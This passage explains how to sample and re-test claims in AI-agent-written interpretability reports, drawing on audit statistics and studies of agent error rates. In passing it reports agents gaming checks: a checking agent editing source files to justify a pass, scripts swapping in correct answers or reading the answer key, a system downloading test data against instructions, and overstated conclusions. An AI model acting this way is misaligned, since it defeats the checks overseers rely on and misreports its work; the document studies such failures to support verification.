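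The guarantee covers changes to the data but not to the settings, which mattered so much for Méloux and colleagues. A method with a systematic flaw would make the same mistake in every repeat, and the procedure would certify that mistake. Still, the option to abstain is worth borrowing for re-tests, since some results will be too close to the threshold between passing and failing to call. When computing an upper bound on the error rate, the checker should count undecided claims as failures, because dropping them would exclude the hardest claims.

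### Setting a tolerance in advance

For a numerical claim, the checker can derive the tolerance from repeated runs. Suppose a report states that removing a head cuts the right answer's lead by 2.0 logits, averaged over 25 prompts. The checker takes a few similar claims from outside the sample, repeats each measurement about ten times on new prompts, and calculates the standard deviation *s* of the results. Using outside claims keeps the checker from seeing the sampled claims' results before setting the tolerance.

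The reported value and the re-test value each carry a random error with standard deviation *s*. If the claim is right and the two errors are independent, the difference between the values has variance *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*². About 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or roughly 2.8*s*. The claim therefore fails the re-test if the two values differ by more than 2.8*s*. If *s* is estimated from only ten runs, the multiplier should be about 3.2 to account for the uncertainty in *s*.

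Suppose the standard deviation of an effect across prompts is half its mean, as Méloux and colleagues often found. A mean effect of 2.0 then has a standard deviation of 1.0, and an average over 25 prompts has *s* = 1.0/√25 = 0.2. The claim passes if the re-test result is between 1.44 and 2.56. This range is so wide that the claim would still pass about 62% of the time if the true effect were 1.5. If both measurements used 100 prompts, *s* would be 0.1, the range would shrink to 1.72 to 2.28, and the claim would pass only about 1% of the time.

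The repeated runs used to set the tolerance have to vary the same things the re-test will vary. Running the same code on the same data usually gives almost the same number each time, so a tolerance based on those runs would be far too strict for a re-test on new prompts.

The rule also assumes that the author didn't report the best of several results. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, chose the range of layers in which suppressing a group of features had the largest effect on the output. The largest of several measured effects tends to be partly due to luck, so a repeat will often produce a smaller one. The checker can allow for this by repeating the selection as well as the measurement.

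A claim with no number needs a tolerance stated in words. For head 2.6, it might be "the previous token receives the most attention in more than half of the examples". Writing the tolerance forces the author to decide what the claim means, which is useful even if nobody re-tests it. Bai and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checklists are brittle when the evidence is mixed. In early runs, their own checking agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. The tolerance should go on the frozen list, and the checker should not be able to change it or the author's files.

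### When the re-test is wrong

Some verdicts will still be wrong. Sensitivity is the probability that a wrong claim fails its re-test, and specificity is the probability that a right claim passes. The 2.8*s* rule is designed to give a specificity of 0.95, but its sensitivity depends on how wrong the claim is and how many prompts the checker uses.

Let π be the true error rate, *p* the rate at which claims fail, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Failures come from wrong claims that the re-test catches and from right claims that it rejects:

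*p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Researchers now use this correction on the verdicts of AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Suppose 10% of claims fail a re-test that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected error rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. If a checker re-tested all 200 claims in the example report and 20 failed, we would expect about 11 real failures and 9 false ones.

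False failures take over as true errors become rarer, because there are more right claims to reject and fewer wrong ones to catch. With the same sensitivity and specificity:

| True error rate | Share of claims that fail | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |

Even a report with no errors would fail about 5% of its re-tests, but the raw failure rate isn't always too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true error rate at which the bias changes direction. With these rates, it is one third. Above that, missed errors outnumber false failures and the raw rate is too low.

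Whether repeating the re-test helps depends on how the checker combines the verdicts. Bai and colleagues ran each automated check three times and recorded a pass only if all three runs passed. If each run had the rates above and erred independently, this rule would raise sensitivity to 99.9% but cut specificity to 86%, a poor tradeoff when most claims are right. A majority vote would improve both, to about 97% and 99%. But one model judging the same claim three times tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

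To estimate the re-test's sensitivity and specificity, the checker needs claims already known to be true or false. The true claims can be findings that several methods have confirmed, and the false ones can be altered versions that name the wrong attention head or reverse an effect. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, and the re-test will almost never catch a flaw it shares with the original experiment.

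The calibration set is finite, so the two estimated rates are uncertain, and this widens the bound. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With *n* re-tests, *m*₀ right claims and *m*₁ wrong claims in the calibration set, it is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose a checker re-tests 100 claims from a very long list and 10 fail. If the checker knew the re-test's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the upper bound on the share of wrong claims would be about 11.7%. If the checker had estimated them from 40 right and 40 wrong claims, the bound would be about 14.4%. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about specificity, because right claims are much more common than wrong ones. If the same estimates came from 70 right and 10 wrong claims, the bound would be about 13.5%. Lee and colleagues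 recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the calibration claims between right and wrong ones.

These bounds rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are few failures, and resampling is an alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The analysis redrew both the papers and these two rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

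That calculation assumes the same two rates for every pair. This is doubtful in a mechanism report, since a re-test that reliably catches a wrong number may often miss a wrong headline claim. Calibrating the re-test separately for each type of claim would be safer, but it needs more claims already known to be true or false.

The correction is also unreliable when the re-test is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply when the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. If Se and Sp are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed failure rate by five. A re-test no better than guessing makes the denominator zero, which is why *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-chance judgement as an assumption of the method.

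If no claim fails, the formula gives a negative error rate, −5.9% with the rates above. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a study of AI agents that handle transactions. An AI judge reported no failures in one batch, although it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. *Catching One in Five* concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate can't be bounded without independent human data.

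A checker who has measured sensitivity but not specificity can still get a cautious upper bound on π. False failures only add to *p*, so *p* is at least Se × π, and π is at most *p*/Se. The checker computes an upper bound on *p* and divides it by the sensitivity. With 10 failures in 100 re-tests, the approximate upper bound on *p* is 14.9%, and dividing by a sensitivity of 0.90 gives 16.6%. The same method works when nothing fails, but the bound depends heavily on the sensitivity. With no failures, the bound is 4.5 times as high at a sensitivity of 0.2 as at 0.9.

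## How often are claims in AI-written research wrong?

A checker who expects 1% of claims to be wrong needs a different plan from one who expects 25%. No published study appears to have re-tested a random sample of claims from agent-written mechanism reports, so the checker has to estimate the error rate from related work on scientific reports, papers by AI agents, and explanations of small artificial networks. Most of the error rates measured for single claims are between about 15% and 45%, but the studies define claims and errors differently.

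### Experts re-test 102 statements

The most direct measurement comes from *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research system built by Edison Scientific. Kosmos receives a dataset and a goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. It writes reports on the results in which every statement cites a publication or a code notebook.

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of these reports and sorted them into results of data analysis, findings from the literature, and syntheses that interpret the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers behind it. For data analysis, this check is at least as demanding as a rewrite. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked for a definite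 verdict.

The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate, with 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for synthesis. The counts in the table are inferred from these percentages, which fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements, or 81 of 102 overall. The intervals are exact binomial intervals, which the next section explains.

| Type of statement | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
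|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 8 of 55 | 14.5% | 6.5% to 26.7% |
| Literature | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 6.1% to 36.9% |
| Synthesis | 8 of 19 | 42.1% | 20.3% to 66.5% |
| All | 21 of 102 | 20.6% | 13.2% to 29.7% |

The intervals are wide, but the gap between data analysis and synthesis is probably real. If both types were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noticed that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

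The overall error rate depends on the mix of statements. Only 19 of the 102 statements were syntheses, but a mechanism report may consist largely of interpretations because it assigns roles to components. If Kosmos's rates applied to a report with equal numbers of measurements and interpretations, 28% of its claims would be wrong.

The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports representative, but the reports were not randomly sampled, and one bad report could account for most of the 21 errors. Statements in the same report also share analyses. On average, each line of discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims based on only eight or nine agent runs, so one faulty run could make several claims wrong.

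### Counting projects instead of claims

Bai and colleagues studied interpretability research, but they counted projects with failures rather than individual claims. Their checking agent, MechEvalAgent, examined ten attempts by agents to replicate published findings, ten agent studies of open questions, and ten code repositories written by people. Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, meaning that the plan, code, results and conclusions did not fit together.

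These figures do not mean that 80% or 90% of the claims were wrong. Suppose a report contains *k* claims and each is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The longer a report is, the more likely it is to contain an error, even if its author is just as careful. If errors are independent and 1% of claims are wrong, a report with 200 claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. We would expect 80% of reports to contain an error if each had ten claims and 15% of claims were wrong, but also if each had 200 claims and only 0.8% were wrong.

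Some of the failures were coding problems rather than wrong claims. The checklist penalises redundant code, and many execution failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes that the research agent soon fixed. The failure rates for individual checks are more informative. On average, consistency checks failed 27.3% of the time and execution checks failed 60% of the time. Consistency checks failed most often because a project reported no test of statistical significance. But each check gives one verdict per project, so a project with one unjustified conclusion gets the same result as a project with fifty.

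*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) allows the two units to be compared on the same work. It re-analyses the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions (84%) on research integrity, but only 469 of the 2,376 individual integrity criteria (20%). With about 18 criteria per submission, 98% of submissions would have failed if failures had occurred independently at that rate. The actual share was lower because the failures were concentrated in certain agents' work.

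The share of faulty projects also depends on what the checklist covers. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 repositories written by agents and found at least one inconsistency in 28 of them (29%). It looked mainly for mismatches between the paper and the code, so the lower figure doesn't show that these agents were more careful.

In one of Bai and colleagues' cases, a study of how a model completes acronyms, an agent reported a correlation as 0.66 instead of 0.72. All three runs of MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy, but the human reviewer reported no problem. The error did not overturn the broader finding, since the replication found a largely similar circuit and a better score.

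The second case concerns the task with Mary and John. The agent measured how much of the model's usual lead for the correct name remained when only the circuit it proposed was active. A good circuit should keep nearly all of it. This one kept −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. A re-run would probably give −4.2% again, which would confirm the number without showing that the conclusion is wrong. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published result.

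Human reviewers can also miss a lot. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours per project and found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and found 51 others, for a total of 118. If the two searches were independent, the capture–recapture estimate would be 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153 issues, including about 15 that neither found. The real number is probably higher because both are likely to miss subtle flaws, although some of the 51 extra issues came from different readings of the checklist.

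### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 individual numbers from 18 of the benchmark's papers, looking in each agent's files for a recorded result that gave the same value for the same quantity. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 came from the wrong source, and 6 did not appear anywhere in the files.

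In the sample, 25% of the numbers were unsupported, but this isn't an estimate for the papers as a whole, because the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automated checker had already certified, and those were more likely to be sound. The weighted results for the held-out part of the sample can be used to correct for this. The checker would certify 23% of all numbers, and 95% of those are traceable, compared with 57% of the remaining numbers. The traceable share is therefore 0.23 × 0.95 + 0.77 × 0.57 = 0.66, so about a third of the numbers are unsupported. The part of the sample that wasn't held out suggests a rate closer to a quarter.

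Both estimates are rough because the held-out part has only 60 usable numbers from eight papers. They may also be too low. When one annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier verdicts, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

After weighting, about four in five unsupported numbers were wrong-source errors, meaning real values reported as something else. One paper presented a standard deviation of 0.045 as an error rate, and another credited a new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. An agent reported the result of a single run as the average of three. In another case, the only match for a claimed multiplier of 1.57 was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. Similar errors could plausibly occur in a mechanism report.

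A re-test must confirm that a reported value belongs to the experiment, model and metric named in the sentence. A program that accepted any matching value in the files passed 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. An interpretability project examined by Bai and colleagues contained this kind of mismatch. The agent reported +0.13 as a neuron's average effect across a multilingual task, but the number came from the translation part alone. A human expert spotted the error, which MechEvalAgent missed.

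Even a traceable number can be false, because the experiment behind it may be flawed. The study also covers only numbers, so it doesn't measure how often agents assign the wrong role to a component.

Error rates also vary greatly between agents. On the criteria that compare a paper with its code, the judge failed OpenAI's astra-6 agent 0% of the time and the six weakest agents 56% to 84% of the time. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could have favoured agents from the same company. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the developers in the same order on a sample of 30 submissions, but passed 12 while the first judge passed 6. A checker therefore can't safely apply one agent's error rate to another agent, or compare rates from different judges.

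The results for one agent, opus-5.5, suggest a reason to sample from the whole claim list. The judge rated opus-5.5 about as highly as OpenAI's sol-5.6, but the automated checker certified only 14% of opus-5.5's numbers, compared with 63% for sol-5.6. The judge examined only a few values per paper, mostly prominent ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that opus-5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly but is less careful with the rest.

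### Explanations of circuits with known answers

The claims closest to those in a mechanism report come from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). To know the right answers, Khan and colleagues used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had built from short programs. One of the programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Each of the 163 components carries out a known step of its program. The agent explaining them also can't rely on a famous published analysis, as it might with GPT-2 small.

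The agent studies one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a role, and tests the proposal with an intervention, for up to three rounds. It then chooses one of five role tags, such as "aggregator", and writes a description. Two AI judges graded each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower grade counted.

| Model running the agent | Wrong tags | Average description score | Wrong account of the whole task |
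|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 0.46 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 0.58 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 0.59 | 17% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 33% | 0.25 | 75% |

The tags are a fairly easy test, since an agent that always chose the most common tag would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are more like the claims in a report, but their average score can't be converted directly into an error rate. Gemini, the best model on this measure, scored 0.59, which could mean that 59% of its descriptions were correct and the rest wrong, or that 18% were correct and 82% partly correct. If a description with any false part counts as wrong, Gemini's error rate is between 41% and 82%.

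Most of the problems came after the agent had formed its hypothesis. Human raters examined 17 components and found that, for the three stronger models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations. The planned tests were often weaker. In one case, the agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, when the component actually recognises each spam word separately. The agent's planned intervention could show that the component mattered for spam, but not that it combined information.

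An agent can also give a correct explanation without testing it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without imposing their workflow. It ran a causal experiment in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network. It still described the overall task correctly 77% of the time, the same rate as the structured agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

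Results on the artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues also tested three of the models on ten components of Meta's open model Llama-3-8B that are involved in adding three numbers. Human raters judged 8 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions fully correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's, and only 1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the artificial networks. Gemini often described a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity only resembled the answer. Because only ten components were tested, the 95% interval for Claude's error rate is wide, from 3% to 56%. Newer models have appeared since and may make fewer mistakes.

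### Planted errors and executed criticisms

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI auditor can find altered claims. They collected 50 claims from each of three AI systems that had built classifiers for variable stars, then altered 25 of each 50 to make the results look better. Because the researchers chose this 50% rate themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such systems make mistakes.

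The auditor did very well when it had good records. Queen and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors that the auditor flags with the share of flagged claims that are wrong. The best auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had the records of their own system, but 0.27 when it saw only the claims.

The high score partly reflects the large number of planted errors. If only 5% of claims were wrong, about four in ten of the claims an auditor flagged would be correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity were both 96.5%. Every auditor also missed one alteration to another system's report. Queen and colleagues had removed a warning that the system chose and evaluated its model on the same data, and a missing warning is harder to notice than a false number.

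Human reviewers also had trouble finding planted errors. Eight reviewers each spent up to an hour on a paper containing several. Four had only the paper and its code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four could also question an AI auditor, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were very small, and some of the unmatched findings may have been real mistakes, but a quick human review that finds little wrong is evidently weak evidence that a report is sound.

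The errors in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues from November 2026, arose naturally. According to Maier's summary, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly about small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. An editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The study's headline conclusion was overturned for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%).

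These percentages don't measure the share of headline conclusions that were wrong. Referees criticise what looks suspicious, so this was a targeted check, and several criticisms may have concerned the same study. Still, a fifth of the supposedly minor objections invalidated the main conclusion, so a checker who dismisses such objections without running the experiment will sometimes miss a serious error.

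Referees who only read the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their sensitivity was therefore 0.69 and their specificity 0.375, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would multiply any error in the observed failure rate by 16.

Maier reports that agents reproduced every headline finding they tested by recomputing it from the output files. But this only shows that the papers matched the files. In one submission, a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A third agent withdrew its own paper after finding leaked answers. Without them, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. Recomputing the score from the original output would presumably have confirmed the 91.7%.

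Queen and colleagues found similar leaks in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Their own system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to, and Kosmos had retrieved the benchmark's labels from the internet. Such a leak can invalidate every accuracy figure that depends on the leaked data, even if the report copies each figure correctly.

### Do interpretations fail more often than numbers?

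Most of the evidence suggests that syntheses are wrong more often than data analyses. Kosmos provides the best comparison because experts judged both kinds of statement in the same reports, finding errors in 42% of syntheses and 15% of data analyses. In Ahmad and colleagues' project, the recomputed numbers all matched, but 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. That mistake would be easy to make in a mechanism report. If removing an attention head has no significant effect in a test on 25 prompts, the head may still matter, because the effect could be small or a backup head could take over.

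*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar difference. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and solved nearly every technical problem they encountered. The human experts' complaints were about the reasoning. For example, the agents gave little justification for their training data and drew a general conclusion from a few examples.

A more favourable audit mainly covers what is easy to verify. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose papers passed all of its developers' checks. Re-running the code reproduced the reported scores, the methods matched the code, and none of the 1,814 references was invented. This suggests that careful design can nearly eliminate some kinds of error, but a paper could pass all of these checks and still explain its results wrongly.

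The misattributed numbers are the main evidence against treating numerical claims as safe, since they suggest that a quarter to a third of the numbers in agents' papers lack support. Much of the disagreement comes from how the numbers were re-tested. Recomputing a score from its own output file checks the arithmetic, whereas Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether the value matches its description. Describing what a number measures takes some interpretation, and agents often get it wrong.

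High error rates in agents' work don't show that people do better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite the program statcheck, which found at least one statistical inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined, though this too is a share of papers rather than of claims. In Ahmad and colleagues' project, two AI judges scored how well papers' claims fitted the evidence, and gave the agents' papers about two points out of ten more than human preprints. But those judges read only the text, and 21 text-only judging set-ups in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled words.

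To start, a checker might assume that 15% to 30% of measured results and about 40% of interpretations are wrong, then adjust for the agent and the strictness of the re-test. If 15% of the claims in the example report were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have only about a 3% chance of containing no wrong claims, compared with 65% if 2% were wrong. The checker should therefore expect some failures and decide how to handle them before drawing the sample. These assumptions can guide the sample size, but they must not be used to calculate the upper bound, which has to hold even if the report is much worse than expected.

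## How many claims must be re-tested to bound the error rate?

If a checker draws 59 claims at random from a very long list and all of them pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is just under 5%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 claims with no failures. These bounds assume simple random sampling and correct re-tests, and they count all claims as equally important. If re-tests sometimes give wrong verdicts, the checker has to adjust the bound.

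### When every claim passes

If a share *p* of the claims on a very long list are wrong, a randomly drawn claim is right with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* drawn claims are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The checker wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the error rate is as high as *p*, so this chance should be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the checker needs 59 re-tests.

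The rule of three approximates the required sample size *n* as 3/*p*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. A sample of this size would contain about three wrong claims on average if the error rate were *p*.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean re-tests needed | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
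| 1% | 299 | 300 |

The rule also gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n* after *n* re-tests that find no errors. Medical researchers use it this way when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no events does not show that a drug is harmless.

Halving the bound roughly doubles the number of re-tests needed, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half. The checker replaces 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, and a 5% bound then takes 90 clean re-tests instead of 59.

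### A list of 200 claims

A report has a finite number of claims, and a checker has no reason to re-test the same one twice. Each time a claim proves correct, wrong claims make up a slightly larger share of those left, so finding no wrong claims becomes unlikely after fewer tests than the simple formula suggests.

Let the list hold *N* claims, of which *b* are wrong. The first claim drawn is right with probability (*N* − *b*)/*N*. If it is, the second is right with probability (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance that all *n* are right is the product

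(*N* − *b*)/*N* × (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *b* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1).

The checker increases *n* until this product falls to 5% or less. In the example report of 200 claims, a 5% error rate means ten wrong claims. The chance of missing all ten is 5.2% with 50 re-tests and 4.9% with 51. A clean sample of 51 therefore gives an upper bound of nine wrong claims, or 4.5% of the list.

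Stricter targets require re-testing most of the list. Ruling out two or more wrong claims takes 155 clean re-tests, and ruling out even one takes 190, because a sample must contain 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of including a single wrong claim. If that much certainty is needed, it makes sense to re-test the remaining ten claims too.

A short program can find these numbers, but there is also a formula for a pocket calculator. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived it for election officials who have to decide how many precincts to recount by hand:

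*n* = (*N* − (*b* − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/*b*)), rounded up.

They prove that the result is never too small, and in their trials on lists of up to 10,000 items it was never more than one too large. For the example report it gives exactly 51, 155 and 190. The formula used earlier to look for omitted attention heads has *N* in place of the first bracket. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) had already proposed that version, which gives 52 instead of 51.

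### Longer reports

A report with 10,000 claims needs hardly more re-tests than one with 200 if the reader cares about the share of claims that are wrong. It needs about fifty times as many if the reader cares about the number. The table gives the clean re-tests needed for three targets:

| Claims on the list | To rule out 5% or more wrong | To rule out ten or more wrong | To rule out any wrong |
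|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 25 | 95 |
| 200 | 51 | 51 | 190 |
| 400 | 55 | 103 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 2,588 | 9,500 |

In a test for a given error rate, each draw has about the same chance of finding a wrong claim, however long the list is. Rivest compares this to taking a handful of well-mixed sand in which a fixed share of the grains are black. The handful will probably contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

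If a list of *N* claims contains ten wrong ones, a random sample of *n* claims misses any particular wrong claim with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and misses all ten with probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^10. The chance of missing all ten depends only on the fraction of the list that is re-tested. To keep it below 5%, the checker must re-test about 26% of the list, however long the list is.

A fixed rule such as "re-test a tenth of the claims" therefore gives weaker assurance for reports with fewer claims. For 200 claims, a tenth is 20, and if they all pass, the upper bound on the error rate is still 13%. For 2,000 claims, a tenth is 200, and the bound is 1.4%. Aslam and colleagues make the same objection to laws that require officials to audit 1% of precincts. By the rule of three, a 1% sample is adequate only if at least 300 precincts would have to be corrupt to change the election outcome.

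Election officials can use the reported margin to work out how many bad precincts could change the outcome. Suppose the winner leads by 1% in a county with 400 equal precincts, and nobody would risk altering more than a fifth of the votes in any one. Moving a fifth of a precinct's votes from one candidate to the other changes the gap there by 40 percentage points, so at least 1/40 of the precincts, or ten, would have to be bad to overturn the result. The officials need 103 clean recounts to rule that out. A mechanism report has no winning margin, so the reader has to choose the tolerable error rate by judgement.

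### How auditors choose the numbers

Auditors face a similar choice when they test a company's controls, which are routine safeguards such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. A payment without approval is a deviation. Auditors call this method attribute sampling because they record only whether each item has a certain attribute, not how much money is at stake.

The international standard for audit sampling is ISA 530, which national regulators adopt with small changes. Under the British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the auditor sets a tolerable rate of deviation and seeks assurance that the actual rate does not exceed it. The auditor also estimates the expected rate beforehand, using knowledge of the company or a few test items.

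PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample, and 10% or more when other tests provide some of it. For the risk of trusting a control too much, it mentions 5% to 10%. The sample must contain 22 items with no errors if the tolerable rate and the risk are both 10%, and 59 if both are 5%. A reader who has no other check on a mechanism report should probably start with 5% for both.

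The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), lists the factors that affect sample size. A lower tolerable rate, a higher expected rate or a higher desired level of assurance requires a larger sample. Population size has a negligible effect when the population is large. When it is small, sampling may be less efficient than other ways of getting evidence, as with the 190 re-tests out of 200.

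These rules are not about to change much. An amendment to the PCAOB standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it changes only one paragraph, on risks unrelated to sampling. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) would update three other international standards but not ISA 530.

### Accepting a bad report and rejecting a good one

A checker who relies on a sample may accept a report whose error rate is above the tolerable rate, or reject one whose error rate is well below it. The FRC standard treats unwarranted trust in a control as the more serious mistake because it can lead to a wrong audit opinion. Unwarranted distrust mostly leads to extra work, which usually shows the auditor that the control was fine.

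The 59-claim plan limits only the risk of accepting a bad report. If 20% of the claims on a long list are wrong, the probability that all 59 pass is about two in a million. But if only 1% are wrong, all 59 pass with probability 0.99^59, or 55%, so the plan rejects this good report about 45% of the time. A checker who re-tests 51 of the 200 claims in the example report will also reject it about 45% of the time if just two of the 200 are wrong.

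One failure therefore means that the sample can't rule out an error rate above 5%, but it doesn't show that the rate is that high. In an audit, further work normally corrects a false alarm, but a reader who discards a report after one failed re-test won't find out if the alarm was false.

The expected error rate shows whether a plan has any chance of succeeding. Under ISA 530, an auditor who expects an unacceptably high deviation rate normally doesn't test the control at all. Many agent-written reports may have error rates that are too high in this sense, since most measured rates for single claims are 15% or more. At 15%, a sample of 59 claims would be free of errors about once in 15,000 attempts. The checker would do better to have the author find and correct errors first, or to ask whether a less accurate report would still be useful.

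### Plans that allow failures

By re-testing more claims, a checker can allow a few failures and still keep the risk of accepting a bad report at 5%. On a long list with error rate *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* re-tests is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from *n*. To allow up to *c* failures, the checker adds these chances for *k* = 0 to *c* and finds the smallest *n* that brings the sum to 5% or less.

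The table gives the plans for a tolerable error rate of 5%. The plans for the example report use the exact calculation for a list of 200 claims, ten of them wrong.

| Failures allowed | Re-tests, long list | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Re-tests, example report | Chance of passing if two claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 51 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 78 | 85% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 101 | 100% |
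| 3 | 153 | 93% | 121 | 100% |

Every plan in the table is equally strict with a bad report, so re-testing more claims only lowers the chance of rejecting a good one. If the example report has two errors, going from 51 re-tests to 78 cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting it from 45% to 15%. With 101 re-tests that chance is zero, because rejection requires three failures and two wrong claims can cause at most two.

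The checker has to choose the plan before starting. Someone who plans 59 re-tests but extends to 93 if one fails, as if that had been the plan, would accept a report with a 5% error rate about 7.5% of the time.

Allowing some re-tests to fail does little to help a report pass if its error rate is much higher than the tolerable rate. If the author's usual error rate is 15%, the tolerable rate has to be well above that for the report to have a fair chance. On a long list, giving such a report a 90% chance of passing takes roughly 70 re-tests if the tolerable rate is 30%, and roughly 150 if it is 25%. A reader might accept those rates for a list of hypotheses to investigate, but hardly for a report used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

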